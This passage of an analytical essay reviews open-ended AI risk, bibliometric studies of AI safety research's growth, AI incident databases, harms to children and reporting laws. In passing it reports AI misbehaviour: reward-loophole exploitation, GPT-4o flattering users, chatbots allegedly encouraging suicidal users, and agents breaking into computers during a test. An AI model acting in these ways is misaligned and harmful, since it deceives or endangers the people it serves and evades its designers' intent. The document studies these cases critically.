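Hughes and colleagues want safety and open-endedness to develop together, because the right safety method may depend on how the system works. They also think that safe systems and useful ones need many of the same things. People can't supervise a system whose products they don't understand, and they can't make much use of those products either. Under their definition, a system that people can no longer learn from isn't open-ended for them. Similarly, a program exploring all of mathematics might end up proving obscure theorems, so people would need a way to direct it even if it posed no danger.

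This argument is attractive because it gives developers who mainly want results a reason to care about safety, but the two goals only partly overlap. A new nerve agent is dangerous even if a chemist understands how it works, and a system doesn't stop running when people stop learning from it. Hughes and his co-authors know that discoveries can be put to harmful uses, and that parts which are safe separately may cause trouble together. For unforeseen trouble, they suggest a system that becomes safer as it encounters new failures. That could work well for small failures, but not for one that people don't survive.

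### Seven risks

Sheth and colleagues turned these concerns into a list in 2026. They are mainly concerned with agents built on language models, and they name seven risks:

1. People can't reliably foresee what an open-ended system will produce, so they can't foresee which products will do harm.
2. More creative freedom makes the system harder to steer, and guidance that worked early on may stop working as the system changes.
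3. Nobody writes the system's values down as an objective. They emerge from the process and can change over time, and several harmless components may behave badly in combination.
4. People may be unable to reproduce a result or trace what led to it.
5. The search may use a great deal of computing power and human effort for little return. One system, FunSearch, needed about a million iterations to discover a useful new method for packing items into bins.
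6. Inventions may arrive faster than society can adapt, people may lose influence over the direction of science, and it may be unclear who is responsible when something goes wrong.
7. Designers have to trade off safety, speed and novelty against each other.

Wasted computing power is a financial concern rather than a safety problem in the usual sense, and society can struggle to keep up with any fast-moving technology. The first four risks on the list are more directly about safety. Sheth and colleagues argue for the first from their formal definition, which requires that some later products be harder to predict than earlier ones. That unpredictability makes danger harder to rule out, though it doesn't make the products more dangerous.

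*AgentGA*, a system in which language-model agents evolve computer code, shows the tracing problem in practice. According to *AgentGA* (2026), neither the language model nor the evolutionary part uses a fixed random seed, the starting number that would let someone repeat the same random choices, so nobody can replay a run from a seed. Ferguson and Lalejini relied on such replays when they reran their three successful populations and recorded the history in detail. Developers of a system like AgentGA would have to record everything the first time. Some loss of traceability is therefore a design choice that developers could reverse, with some drawbacks, rather than an unavoidable result of open-endedness.

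Open-ended systems are also less clearly a separate class than Sheth and her co-authors suggest. They say that these systems, unlike the ones ordinary safety research studies, have no fixed objective. But they also adopt Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness, and one of the main examples given by Hughes and colleagues is AlphaGo, the program that beat one of the world's best players at the board game Go. AlphaGo had a fixed objective, which was to win. It counts as open-ended because it kept finding strategies that surprised human players and that they could learn from.

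Surprises are common in other kinds of AI as well. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 26 accounts of AI systems doing things their makers didn't expect. The co-authors include Clune and Lehman, who wrote the 2020 paper with one other person. *AI Finds A Way* concludes that surprising creativity is a general feature of complex learning systems, not just evolutionary ones. Much of it comes from directed search, as when programs find loopholes in the rewards their designers wrote.

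The difference between open-ended and other AI is probably one of degree, but it has practical consequences. When an open-ended system produces something nobody imagined, its designer may have no stated purpose to compare the result with. The designer of a robot vacuum that earns rewards by spilling its own dirt can see that this isn't what the robot is for.

### Can safety, speed and novelty all be maximised?

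The seventh risk is a claim about how the others interact. Sheth and colleagues say that improving an open-ended system in any two of safety, speed (how quickly it generates new products) and novelty (how original those products are) necessarily makes the third worse. They call this trade-off structural and say it arises from the core properties of open-ended exploration.

They illustrate the claim with a triangle and the example of the agent software OpenClaw, but they don't derive it from their definition or anything else. Within 60 days of its launch, OpenClaw reportedly had more than 300,000 users, and its community registry held over 5,400 add-on skills. A security audit found 512 vulnerabilities in the registry. This shows that a product can grow faster than its security, but the same thing happens to ordinary software. To support the claim, they would need to show that a slower or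 less inventive version would have been safer, and that nothing else could have made OpenClaw equally safe.

The claim is too strong as stated. Fixing a fault that both slows a system down and leaks its users' passwords would make the system faster and safer without making it less original. A weaker version, that no system can maximize speed, safety and originality at once, is much more plausible, although the same is true of many things people design.

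A simple model shows where a real trade-off might come from. Suppose a system produces $v$ new designs a day, a fraction $p$ of them are dangerous, and reviewers can check $c$ a day without making mistakes. If the company releases everything that the reviewers don't stop, the expected number of dangerous designs it releases each day is

$$p \times \max(0,\; v - c).$$

Suppose 1% of designs are dangerous and the reviewers can check 50 a day. Going from 20 designs a day to 40 doesn't reduce safety, because the reviewers can still check them all. At 200 a day, the company releases 150 unchecked designs, of which 1.5 are dangerous on average. If the designs also become so strange that the reviewers can check only 20 a day, that average rises to 1.8. If better tools let the reviewers check all 200, it falls to zero.

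In this model, the conflict depends on how much people can check, which can change. Sheth and her co-authors seem to agree in practice, since they propose automated overseers that adapt along with the system. Such overseers would be much less attractive if every gain in safety required an equal loss of speed or novelty. They also suggest that designers decide openly how much risk to accept, allowing more exploration in art or games than in drug discovery, for example. This advice is sensible whether the trade-off is a law or only a common difficulty.

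### Three objections

Sheth and colleagues discuss three opposing views, one of which is that groups of agents may learn to cooperate and regulate themselves, so that safe behaviour emerges without anyone imposing it. Some researchers think this, but Sheth and colleagues reply that coordination isn't evidence of safety, and that cooperation in a controlled experiment may not last in a longer and less restricted setting. They are right, since burglars can cooperate with each other and still harm other people. It still makes sense to study which conditions lead to friendly behaviour, as the 2020 paper recommended, but someone would have to show that the friendliness extends to people outside the group.

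A better objection is that open-ended methods make AI safer. They can generate a huge variety of attacks on a model so that its developers can fix the weaknesses. The thesis *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) argues that agents trained on a constantly growing range of challenges cope better with unfamiliar tasks and other agents they haven't met. Sheth and her co-authors call this an important point in favour of open-endedness, and want to use open-ended systems to test other AI. But they reply that the same mechanisms can also produce failures that are harder to predict as a system moves beyond what people have evaluated.

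A developer can use open-ended search during training, then freeze the resulting agent and test it like any other product. This would keep much of the gain in robustness without deploying a system that keeps changing. So the evidence for robustness is a good reason for open-ended training but only a weak reason to deploy open-ended agents.

The remaining objection is that these systems are inherently hard to constrain, so safety measures might fail, or might work only by removing the creativity that made the system worth building. Some sceptics also worry that too much caution will delay valuable discoveries. Sheth and her co-authors answer that they don't want to restrict development broadly, and that finding risks early can prevent both accidents and hasty overregulation.

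That addresses the worry about delay but not the possibility that the constraints won't work. Ecoffet and colleagues acknowledged that existing evidence couldn't settle whether the tension between creativity and control can be resolved. If it can't, the sceptics' premise supports a stricter conclusion than theirs, because a system that nobody can constrain is a poor choice for running a hospital or a power grid.

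Researchers also disagree somewhat about what "before" should mean. Sheth and her co-authors say in their introduction that people must address the risks before further development, while their title and abstract refer to deployment. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) rejects this sequence and says that work on capability and safety must proceed together, because the mechanism that makes a system open-ended also makes it hard to constrain. Hughes and his co-authors take a similar line. Joint development seems more realistic, since it is difficult to test a safety method for a kind of system that nobody has built.

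This needn't conflict with putting safety first at release. Researchers could build an open-ended system in a closed environment, develop safeguards alongside it, and refuse to deploy it until the safeguards work. Sheth and her co-authors want policymakers to require audits of sufficiently capable systems, and they want companies to test their safeguards and involve outside evaluators. But they don't say what result would be good enough to deploy a system.

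## Did harms from deployed systems drive the field's growth?

Ecoffet and colleagues wrote in 2020 that unintended harm from deployed AI systems motivates a growing field of safety research. This could mean that the harms came before the growth, that safety researchers cite them to explain their work, or that the harms caused the growth. The last reading is more interesting, and it implies that there would be fewer safety papers today if AI systems had hurt fewer people.

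Dates can show whether the harms came before the field's growth, and papers can show whether researchers cite them. Showing that the harms caused the growth requires a comparison, for example between failures that made the news and similar failures that few people heard about. If harm drives research, the number of papers on the publicised failures should have grown faster than the number on the others.

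### Harms before the growth, and harms in introductions

Some harms came before the field's growth. The harmful failures that Raji and colleagues reviewed go back to 2012, and the number of safety papers began to climb in about 2015 or 2016. But hardly anyone was keeping systematic records then. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) dates the initiatives to document AI incidents to 2018 and later. Some of the best-documented cases also came too late to explain how the growth began. Uber's test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and Obermeyer and colleagues published their study of the hospital software in 2019. Earlier accidents may still have influenced researchers, who can react to a newspaper story without a database.

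Coming first is weak evidence that something drove the field's growth. Norbert Wiener warned about learning machines in 1949, before any of these accidents, so by that test his warning would be the likelier cause.

Researchers do cite the failures of deployed systems. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (Chen, Gong and colleagues, 2024) mentions in its introduction that the technology news site CNET used AI to write articles about personal finance, and that an internal review later found factual errors in more than half of them. The introduction also gives the rapid spread of language models as a reason for concern, so we can't tell from it whether the survey would exist without the CNET story, though it probably would.

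Researchers also have an incentive to mention harm. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, the 2020 paper that introduced the AI Incident Database, suggests that researchers can show why their work matters by citing incidents it might help to prevent. This is not dishonest, but a researcher can choose a topic first and look for a suitable incident afterwards, and readers cannot tell from the finished paper which came first.

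### Counting the papers

In *AI safety*, an early count of papers in the field, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) searched three databases for work published from 1985 to 2019 on eleven topics. They adjusted their searches until about 90% of a sample of the results were relevant. They found strong growth from 2015, with the largest contribution from research on how to interpret and explain what AI models do. Reward hacking and safely interrupting a machine received much less attention.

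Juric and colleagues wrote that the unforeseen effects of mass adoption had put AI safety "into the public eye", and that near-term uses in areas such as medicine and transport were driving the fastest-growing topics. They didn't test either claim or read all the papers, and they warned that the number of places to publish had increased. The most common techniques in their collection include decision trees and fuzzy systems, so it probably contains many papers whose authors wouldn't have said they worked on AI safety.

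AI research as a whole was growing quickly too. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) counts 1,206 papers at five leading conferences in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024. If safety research had grown at the same rate, it would have expanded tenfold even without accidents to prompt it. A rising number of safety papers is therefore weak evidence that accidents drove the growth, unless safety's share of all AI papers is rising as well.

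Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) read the papers in their review, *AI Safety for Everyone*. They searched two databases for work on AI that used words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", then followed references from 11 influential papers. Their searches ended on 1 November 2023, and they kept 383 of the 2,783 candidates. They found increasing growth since 2016 and a great deal of work on practical problems in existing systems. The largest group of papers was about noise and outliers, such as mislabelled training examples or corrupted images. The smallest was about "undesirable behaviour", which includes machines that resist correction or tamper with their own rewards.

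This is good evidence that much safety research is about present systems, but a researcher can study a present system without responding to any harm it has caused. Someone might make an image classifier cope better with noise simply because it scores badly on noisy images. The result also depends on the review's selection rules. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh dropped papers that didn't state a clear need for safe AI, and they left out online forums and most preprints, where much of the discussion of future systems takes place. They say only that they assume the development and deployment of deep learning partly caused the field's growth, and deployment can attract researchers whether or not it harms anyone.

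### Do safety researchers learn from people who document harm?

AI ethics researchers have done much of the work documenting harm from deployed systems. If that harm drives safety research, we might expect safety and ethics researchers to collaborate fairly often. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) used keywords and then a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 that appeared at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They mapped the co-authorships and report that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field.

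This figure overstates the separation. Among authors with at least two papers, 51% had work that matched keywords from both fields. The collection also lacks the 2025 papers from NeurIPS and ICML, two of the largest conferences. A safety researcher can also learn from a study of hospital software without writing a paper with the people who ran it.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh come closer to measuring that kind of influence in a 2026 study of 3,555 papers, including preprints from AI laboratories. About 60% of the safety papers never mention AI ethics, and most of the rest mention it only in passing. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe ethics research as concerned with injustice and tangible harms, and safety research as mainly anticipating risks from capabilities that AI systems may develop.

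So there is little sign that safety researchers take their problems from the literature on harm. They may still learn about harm in other ways. OpenAI, for example, learned from its own product that GPT-4o was flattering people. A company that learns this way may change its training without publishing anything, and studies of publications would miss that.

### What the new papers are about

The largest of these studies is by Silva and Oduro, who had a language model classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences using their titles and abstracts. The number of safety papers grew from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of the total) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). This 38-fold increase is partly because the conferences nearly tripled in size, but safety's share still rose about 13-fold. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026) also finds the steepest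 growth in safety and robustness topics.

The share of ethics papers stayed between about 5% and 7%, which counts against the view that harm drove the growth of safety. Silva and Oduro trace AI ethics to studies of the harm done by deployed systems in face analysis, health care and search. If more harm leads to more research, the share of ethics papers should have grown a lot too, since ethics is the field that studies this harm most directly.

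Only 11.3% of the safety abstracts mention harm to people or social groups. The share was 10.6% in 2020–22, so it hardly changed as the field grew. Just 0.8% of the papers use evidence from deployed systems. Critics of AI safety use these figures to argue that the field neglects people AI has already hurt.

But the figures don't fit the story about future catastrophe much better. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers, or 1.3%, are mainly about controlling untrustworthy AI, scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. The table shows some of the more common topics and two small ones that deal with harm more directly.

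| Main topic | Papers | Abstracts that mention harm to people |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability (how models work inside) | 761 | 2% |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) | 422 | 22% |
| Alignment training (training a model to behave as people want) | 398 | 17% |
| Adversarial robustness (resisting deliberately misleading inputs) | 127 | 7% |
| Safeguards | 124 | 8% |
| Scalable oversight | 113 | 5% |
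| Evaluations of harm and trustworthiness | 91 | 26% |
| Auditing and third-party evaluation | 13 | 46% |

The first three topics make up 72% of the safety papers. They cover understanding models, breaking them and training them to behave as intended. A researcher could work on any of these in response to an accident, out of fear of extinction, or because the problem is interesting and publishable.

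Both figures could also be low because of how they were measured. An abstract has little room for motivation, so a story like CNET's usually goes in the introduction. A paper that tests attacks on a popular chatbot studies a product people use, but it may count only as using automated metrics. A researcher who hopes to detect scheming by examining a model's internals may count as working on interpretability.

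The research most concerned with future systems may also be missing because nobody submitted it to a conference. Silva and Oduro leave out preprints, workshops and company reports. Juric and colleagues noted that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute) had decided not to publish most of its work for security reasons. The 1.3% is a fair estimate of how much attention these subjects get at major conferences, but not of how many safety researchers worry about catastrophe.

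### How the definitions shape the results

These studies disagree about what safety research is like partly because they count different papers. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched for the word "robust", so they found many papers on robustness. Silva and Oduro define safety as work on highly capable systems. They put robustness and explanation of narrower models into a separate "reliability" class, but still count interpretability and the robustness of language models as safety. Many of the papers about noise and outliers that dominate the 2025 review would probably not count as safety research under this narrower definition.

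Silva and Oduro measured the difference by looking up papers that Roytburg and Miller had classified. Their own first screening matched 81.1% of the ethics labels, but it put only 27.3% of the 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had labeled as safety in that category. The rest went under general machine learning (32.1%), reliability (31.0%) and ethics (9.6%).

Accidents are most likely to lead to research on making narrow, deployed systems more reliable, which the narrow definition excludes from safety. For example, a method that helps a hospital's diagnostic software recognise unfamiliar scans would count as reliability research under that definition. Leaving out such papers and counting work on discrimination as ethics both probably lower the share of safety papers that mention harm to people or draw on deployed systems.

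A broad definition has the opposite effect. It includes thousands of papers on ordinary reliability, which makes the field look bigger and all but guarantees that it looks practical. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) counts 1,178 papers on "safety and reliability" among 9,439 generative AI papers from five companies and six universities, or about one in eight.

The field's growth is harder to explain away, since it appears under both broad and narrow definitions of AI safety. But the motive the papers seem to support depends on the definition.

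### Founders, researchers and funders

Founding documents are more explicit about motives than conference abstracts. The AI Alignment Forum, a website where safety researchers discuss technical work, says it exists mainly because "misaligned powerful AIs may pose the greatest risk to our civilization" (quoted in Harding and Kirk-Giannini). Critch and Krueger wrote their 2020 agenda mainly for researchers who already had some interest in preventing human extinction, and said that it neglected many other safety problems. Amodei and colleagues built their 2016 agenda around accidents instead.

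These documents show why their authors wanted a field, but the thousands of people who joined later may have had other reasons. About five years after the number of safety papers began to grow, Critch and Krueger themselves remarked on how little technical writing there was about existential risk from AI. So if fear of extinction caused the early growth, it still led to few technical papers on extinction.

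Surveys can include ordinary researchers as well as founders. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), 77% of the AI experts surveyed agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Safety researchers agreed most strongly, averaging 4.71 out of 5, while academics and engineers both averaged below 4. Safety researchers also mostly disagreed that people overstate catastrophic risks.

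This makes it quite likely that concern about catastrophe is common in the field, but it doesn't show that the concern brought people in. Someone might join a safety team for the salary or the research problems and pick up the concern from colleagues later. To study motives, researchers would have to survey people, preferably soon after they joined, about why they did so and whether an accident influenced the decision.

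Funding may have contributed to the growth regardless of what people believed. The Future of Life Institute awarded $6.5 million in research grants in 2015, close to the start of the growth. Roytburg and Miller also say that effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, has heavily influenced the field by making existential risk a moral priority. But research takes time, so grants from 2015 can't have caused much of that year's increase. They also wouldn't obviously explain why interpretability grew most. Later donors may have been following the growth as well as causing it, since a field with many promising researchers is easier to fund.

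Papers' acknowledgements can help here, because researchers usually thank their funders in them. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) uses them to trace industry money in AI research from 2018 to 2022. That period ends before the sharpest rise in safety research, so it can tell us little about that rise. The method also misses a company's spending on its own researchers, who may have no outside grant to acknowledge.

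### The jump from 2023 to 2024

Under the narrow definition, the number of safety papers rose from 160 (1.5%) in 2023 to 580 (4.0%) in 2024. If their share had stayed the same, the larger conferences of 2024 would have included about 216 safety papers, so conference growth does not explain the remaining 360 or so.

The field's growth has too many possible causes to single out harms from deployed systems. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, giving researchers and the public easy access to a capable language model. Errors in CNET's AI-written articles became public in January 2023, and the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction that May. Companies that released rival chatbots needed people to control how those systems behaved. The Bletchley summit followed in November 2023, along with the British and American government institutes for AI safety.

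Timing narrows this list only a little. Researchers submit conference papers months before they appear, so the government institutes probably came too late to account for much of the jump. The institutes could have contributed more to the rise from 4.0% to 6.4% the following year. Most of the other causes were already present when researchers were writing the 2024 papers.

Suppose harms, safety grants and access to chatbots all doubled during that period. Harms might then account for 2 of the 2.5 percentage points that safety gained, and grants and access for 0.25 each. Or access might account for 2 points, and harms and grants for 0.25 each. The annual totals would be the same in both cases.

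The causes of the field's growth also affect one another. If a government founded an institute because a chatbot's mistakes had alarmed the public, harm would have contributed to the growth indirectly. But the government might equally have been responding to warnings about human extinction.

One clue is the change in what safety papers study. Work on understanding models fell from 55.9% of safety papers in 2020 to 32.5% in 2025, while work on attacking, evaluating and constraining models rose from 18% to 60%. Silva and Oduro connect this change with the deployment of chat models. Theoretical research on how ideal agents should reason fell from 17.6% to 0.6% of safety papers, although the number of these papers was about six in 2020 and eight in 2025. Its share fell because many other people had joined the field to work on language models.

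Deployment probably drove much of the field's recent growth by giving researchers a new kind of system to experiment on, which anyone could use and try to break. It is unclear how much the harm caused by those systems added to this growth, and we can't determine that from annual totals.

### Data that could separate the causes

A well-publicised failure offers a better test. OpenAI withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025. Researchers could count papers on flattery by language models before and after that date, and compare them with papers on a similar fault that had no public failure, such as overconfidence. Suppose that papers on flattery rose from 10 a month to 40, while papers on overconfidence rose from 10 to 25. The estimated effect of the failure would be

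$$(40 - 10) - (25 - 10) = 15 \text{ papers a month}.$$

The comparison controls for anything that increased research on both faults, such as better models or more money. It works only if research on the two would otherwise have grown at about the same rate, which researchers could check in data from earlier years. Repeating the comparison for many failures would guard against choosing one that became fashionable for some other reason.

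Even then, researchers might be responding to publicity more than to harm. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) addresses a similar problem in estimating whether AI is becoming more dangerous, because people report more incidents when they are paying attention. Its model combines incident records with data on how much people use a system, such as the miles self-driving cars have travelled, and allows for delays in reporting. It also uses Google search data to distinguish changes in risk from bursts of interest. Adding counts of research papers to such data could show whether the number of papers rises more with harm or with publicity.

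To test the effect of funding, researchers would need the starting dates of grants as well as acknowledgements. If safety papers increased just as quickly among researchers without safety grants, funding would be a less convincing explanation. To test the effect of hiring, researchers could use career histories to see whether new safety authors changed jobs before they changed subjects. They could also compare companies with universities, as *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* does. If company hiring started the growth, companies' output should have risen before universities' output did.

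The effect of government institutes is harder to isolate. Researchers could start by comparing countries that founded one in 2023 with countries that didn't, but an institute in London can fund or inspire research in Toronto, so the comparison would understate the effect.

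## What incident records show, and whether accidents lead to fixes

Accidents can still be useful if people learn from them, even if they caused little of the growth in safety research. Learning from an accident means recording it, finding out why it happened and changing whatever was responsible. Records of AI accidents are now fairly good, but the work of finding and fixing their causes is much less developed.

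### Two ways of recording incidents

The AI Incident Database, which opened in 2020, accepts reports from anyone. Human editors decide whether an AI system was involved enough for a report to count, then group reports of the same event under one incident number. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, human editing produces better records than automation but is slow, and the database's coverage favours high-profile events and those reported in English-language media.

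The editors also search for cases themselves. Reports of faked media around an election in Kosovo led Daniel Atherton, who works on the database, to search the local press for earlier events that foreign media had ignored. As a result, at least 15 of the 148 incidents that the database added between May and July 2026 concern Kosovo. Atherton (2026) warns in *AI Incident Roundup* that such clusters partly reflect what the editors were researching and don't measure how often harm occurs in a country.

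The OECD's monitor is almost entirely automated. According to the OECD, it starts with a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models discard events that involve no actual or plausible harm from AI and label the rest as incidents or hazards. The models also label each article separately, and if most of an event's articles get a different label from the event, the software changes the event's label. To avoid counting an event twice, the software finds the ten existing summaries most similar to the new one, and a language model judges whether any of them belongs with it.

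This method finds many more events, including 435 incidents in January 2026, but it may count the same harm twice. The software adds articles to an event for only four days, and later articles are likely to become a separate event. Lawsuits often come months after the harm, so the monitor could count a death once when it happens and again when the family sues. The OECD doesn't verify the news reports. It also changed its method in November 2024 and is still relabelling older events, so some of the rise across that date may come from the change.

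MIT's incident tracker relies on language models to sort the AI Incident Database's reports, but the models may not classify incidents as people would. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study that tested this by comparing eight models with expert reviewers.

Neither record can include harms that nobody notices. The patients whom the hospital software passed over could not have known that a different label would have got them extra help, so they had nothing to tell a reporter.

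### More incidents every year

Stanford's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, takes its yearly totals from the AI Incident Database. *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (Stanford HAI, 2024) gave 123 incidents for 2023. *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (Reuel, 2025) gave 233 for 2024, 56.4% more than in 2023. That implies a revised total of 149 for 2023, about a fifth higher than the figure first reported. The 2026 edition gives 362 for 2025, and that total will probably grow too.

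For 2026 there are only counts of new entries. According to Atherton, the database added 108 incidents from November 2025 to January 2026, 109 in the next three months and 148 in the three after that. These 365 entries in nine months can't be compared with the lower total for 2025, because they include older events, such as a fake advertisement from 2023 that used the footballer Luka Modrić. They also leave out several agent incidents from late July, which the editors processed after the cutoff.

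Many of the new entries involve misuse rather than accidents. Of the 148 from May to July, Atherton puts 27 under scams and impersonation, 25 under political influence and 12 under sexual images. These three groups are mostly misuse and make up 43% of the total. The groups that most clearly consist of accidents are errors in court filings and other formal records (19) and failures of cars, robots and other machines (18), which together make up 25%.

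### Why a count is not a rate

Recorded incidents rose about 2.4-fold from 2023 to 2025. Over roughly the same period, ChatGPT's weekly users rose about eightfold, from 100 million in November 2023 to 800 million in October 2025, according to OpenAI. The number of recorded incidents per million weekly ChatGPT users therefore fell about 70%, from 1.49 in 2023 to 0.45 in 2025.

Dividing the number of incidents by the number of ChatGPT users does not show that AI became safer, because many of the incidents had nothing to do with ChatGPT. They include wrongful arrests after facial recognition errors and crashes of self-driving cars.

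Even with the right group of users, the answer would depend on how much harm goes unrecorded. If $U$ is the number of users, $h$ is the number of harmful events per user and $r$ is the share of those events that the database records, then the number of recorded incidents is

$$N = U \times h \times r.$$

If the database recorded 10% of harmful events in 2023, there were about 15 harmful events per million users that year. If it still recorded 10% in 2025, the true rate fell by 70%. If it recorded only 3%, the true rate stayed the same, and if it recorded 1%, the true rate tripled. Nobody knows which of these is closest. Editors can process only so many reports, which would lower the recorded share as AI use grows. Reuel suggests that people who know more about AI may report more incidents, which would raise the recorded share.

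The totals also don't reflect how many people each incident affects. Discord's automated moderation reportedly banned more than 8,000 users by mistake in July 2026, and this counts as one incident. An attempt to get money from a Florida couple with a fake picture of their missing puppy also counts as one.

A survey of business leaders by the AI Index and the consultancy McKinsey comes closer to a rate, because respondents reported whether their organisations had had an incident. The share reporting an incident was 8% in both 2024 and 2025. Among those organisations, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. So incidents seem to have become more frequent at the affected organisations, while the share of organisations affected stayed the same. The survey left out China, and some organisations may not notice their incidents or want to admit to them.

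Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, call the yearly totals severe underestimates and read their rise as a sign that AI companies are deploying systems faster than anyone can check them. The first claim is very likely right. The second may be right, but the totals can't support it without a measure of how much people use AI and how much of the harm the database records.

### Recorded harms to children

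Incident records show the range of harms better than their frequency. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen et al., 2026) collects 1,331 publicly reported incidents in which AI harmed someone under 18 or plausibly could have. Most (1,143) came from the OECD's monitor and only 47 from the AI Incident Database. The researchers gave each incident one code for the failure most directly involved and, where the reports allowed, one for the harm to the child.

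The largest group of harms, with 475 incidents, concerned children's dignity and how others saw them, and most of these involved sexual images. In 2023, students in Almendralejo, Spain, used an app to turn ordinary photographs of their classmates into fake nudes. Another 409 incidents involved psychological harm, such as compulsive use or encouragement of self-harm. In 135 incidents, a child lost some freedom or right. For example, armed police handcuffed a student at a school near Baltimore after a weapons detector mistook his bag of chips for a gun. Physical injury and other direct harm to health accounted for 85 incidents.

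The researchers attributed 196 of the incidents, or 15%, mainly to a technical failure of the AI. They attributed 297 to misuse, 59 to poor handling of private data and 779 to how people had designed, deployed or governed the product. The Baltimore case counts as technical, but the mistake would have mattered much less if the school had checked the bag before armed police responded. This fits Raji and Dobbe's argument that safety researchers focus too narrowly on the model.

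The exact split is less reliable. When two coders classified the same 150 incidents, their agreement about the type of failure was 0.67 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and researchers usually want at least 0.8 before drawing firm conclusions. Some classifications are also debatable. Snap put a chatbot in an app popular with teenagers, and the chatbot discussed unsuitable topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. Jiao and colleagues count this as a deployment failure, but it is arguably a model failure too if the model can't adjust to a 13-year-old user.

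They also point out that news reports can miss harms such as a child slowly coming to depend on a chatbot, because there may never be an event for a journalist to describe. None of the 1,331 records contains a child's own account.

### Lawsuits over chatbots and suicide

Some of the most serious claims in the records concern people who died after long conversations with chatbots. A 14-year-old boy died by suicide in 2024 after months of talking to a character on the service Character.AI. A lawsuit alleges that the chatbot lacked proper safeguards and encouraged him to take his life. Atherton reports that another lawsuit, filed in January 2026, alleges that ChatGPT reinforced and romanticised a Colorado man's suicidal thoughts before his death. The AI Incident Database's *Chatbot developers* page lists a case from Lebanon in which the parents of a 15-year-old boy allege that ChatGPT reinforced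 his suicidal thinking and failed to intervene when he expressed his intent.

These are allegations, and it is hard to establish what caused a suicide. A product with hundreds of millions of users will have many who are suicidal for other reasons, so a person's use of it before dying is weak evidence that it contributed. The transcript can be much better evidence, because it may show that the chatbot encouraged the person or ignored a plain statement of intent.

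Safety researchers can learn from such a transcript without settling the cause of death, because a chatbot that encourages a suicidal user has failed even if the user survives. Jiao and colleagues add that in the Character.AI case, the relationship as a whole could do harm without any single message breaking a safety rule. If so, a developer who tests one reply at a time could miss the problem, and would need to test conversations that last for weeks.

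### What happens after an aircraft accident

The AI Incident Database compares itself to aviation databases, which exist so that people can learn from past failures. But those databases are only one part of a larger system.

American airlines must notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) immediately after an accident. The NTSB is independent of the airlines, the manufacturers and the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and it has legal power to obtain evidence. It publishes the probable cause and recommends changes. The FAA can then issue an airworthiness directive, and nobody may legally fly an affected aircraft that doesn't comply. Williams and Scurrell point out that independent oversight starts earlier, because a manufacturer can't certify its own design.

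Even this system can get the fix wrong. In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia after flight-control software, responding to false readings from a faulty sensor, repeatedly pushed its nose down. The American regulator at first required only new instructions for pilots. A second aircraft crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, bringing the total deaths to 346. Regulators then used their authority to ground every aircraft of the type, and the American regulator required new software before any could return to service.

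By contrast, car manufacturers didn't have to follow the NTSB's recommendation after the Autopilot crash near Williston.

Some AI failures recur even after courts and newspapers have made them well known. In a 2025 case against Frontier Airlines, a court sanctioned a lawyer over citation errors from ChatGPT. In April 2026, the prominent law firm Sullivan & Cromwell reportedly filed an emergency motion with similar AI-generated errors. The errors might still have become rarer per filing, since more lawyers now use AI. However, courts penalize the lawyers, who can check for errors but can't fix the program that generates them.

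Other failures enter the record only years later. Two entries in the AI Incident Database allege that navigation systems misled surgeons during sinus operations, one in 2022 and one in May 2023, and that each error contributed to a patient's stroke. The editors added both entries in 2026, so a surgeon who searched the database between the two operations would not have found the first case.

### The new duties to report

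Jiao and colleagues found no mandatory channel for reporting incidents that involve children. All of their cases came from voluntary databases that rely on journalists, lawsuits and campaigners. Several new laws do require companies to report some AI incidents, but not all of these laws apply yet.

| Law | Who must report | Deadline | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers of AI for sensitive uses, such as hiring | 15 days, or less for deaths and disrupted infrastructure | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system |
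| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Developers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above $10^{25}$ training operations | Without undue delay | 2 August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of the most capable models | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |

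The EU's Digital Omnibus, a law that amended the AI Act in July 2026, set the later dates for high-risk systems. It postponed the duties of these systems' providers, though Jiao and colleagues write that the Act "already" obliges them to report serious incidents.

The laws also require companies to report only serious incidents. The EU's definition of a serious incident includes death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. SB 53 is narrower and covers events such as a death or injury after a developer loses control of a model, or harm from a "catastrophic risk", one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage.

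Most of the accidents described so far would fall outside SB 53. The hospital software and Michigan's fraud detector were far too small to count as frontier models. GPT-4o was much larger, but its flattery isn't on the list. It is unclear whether a developer would have to report agents that broke into another company's computers during a test if nobody was hurt.

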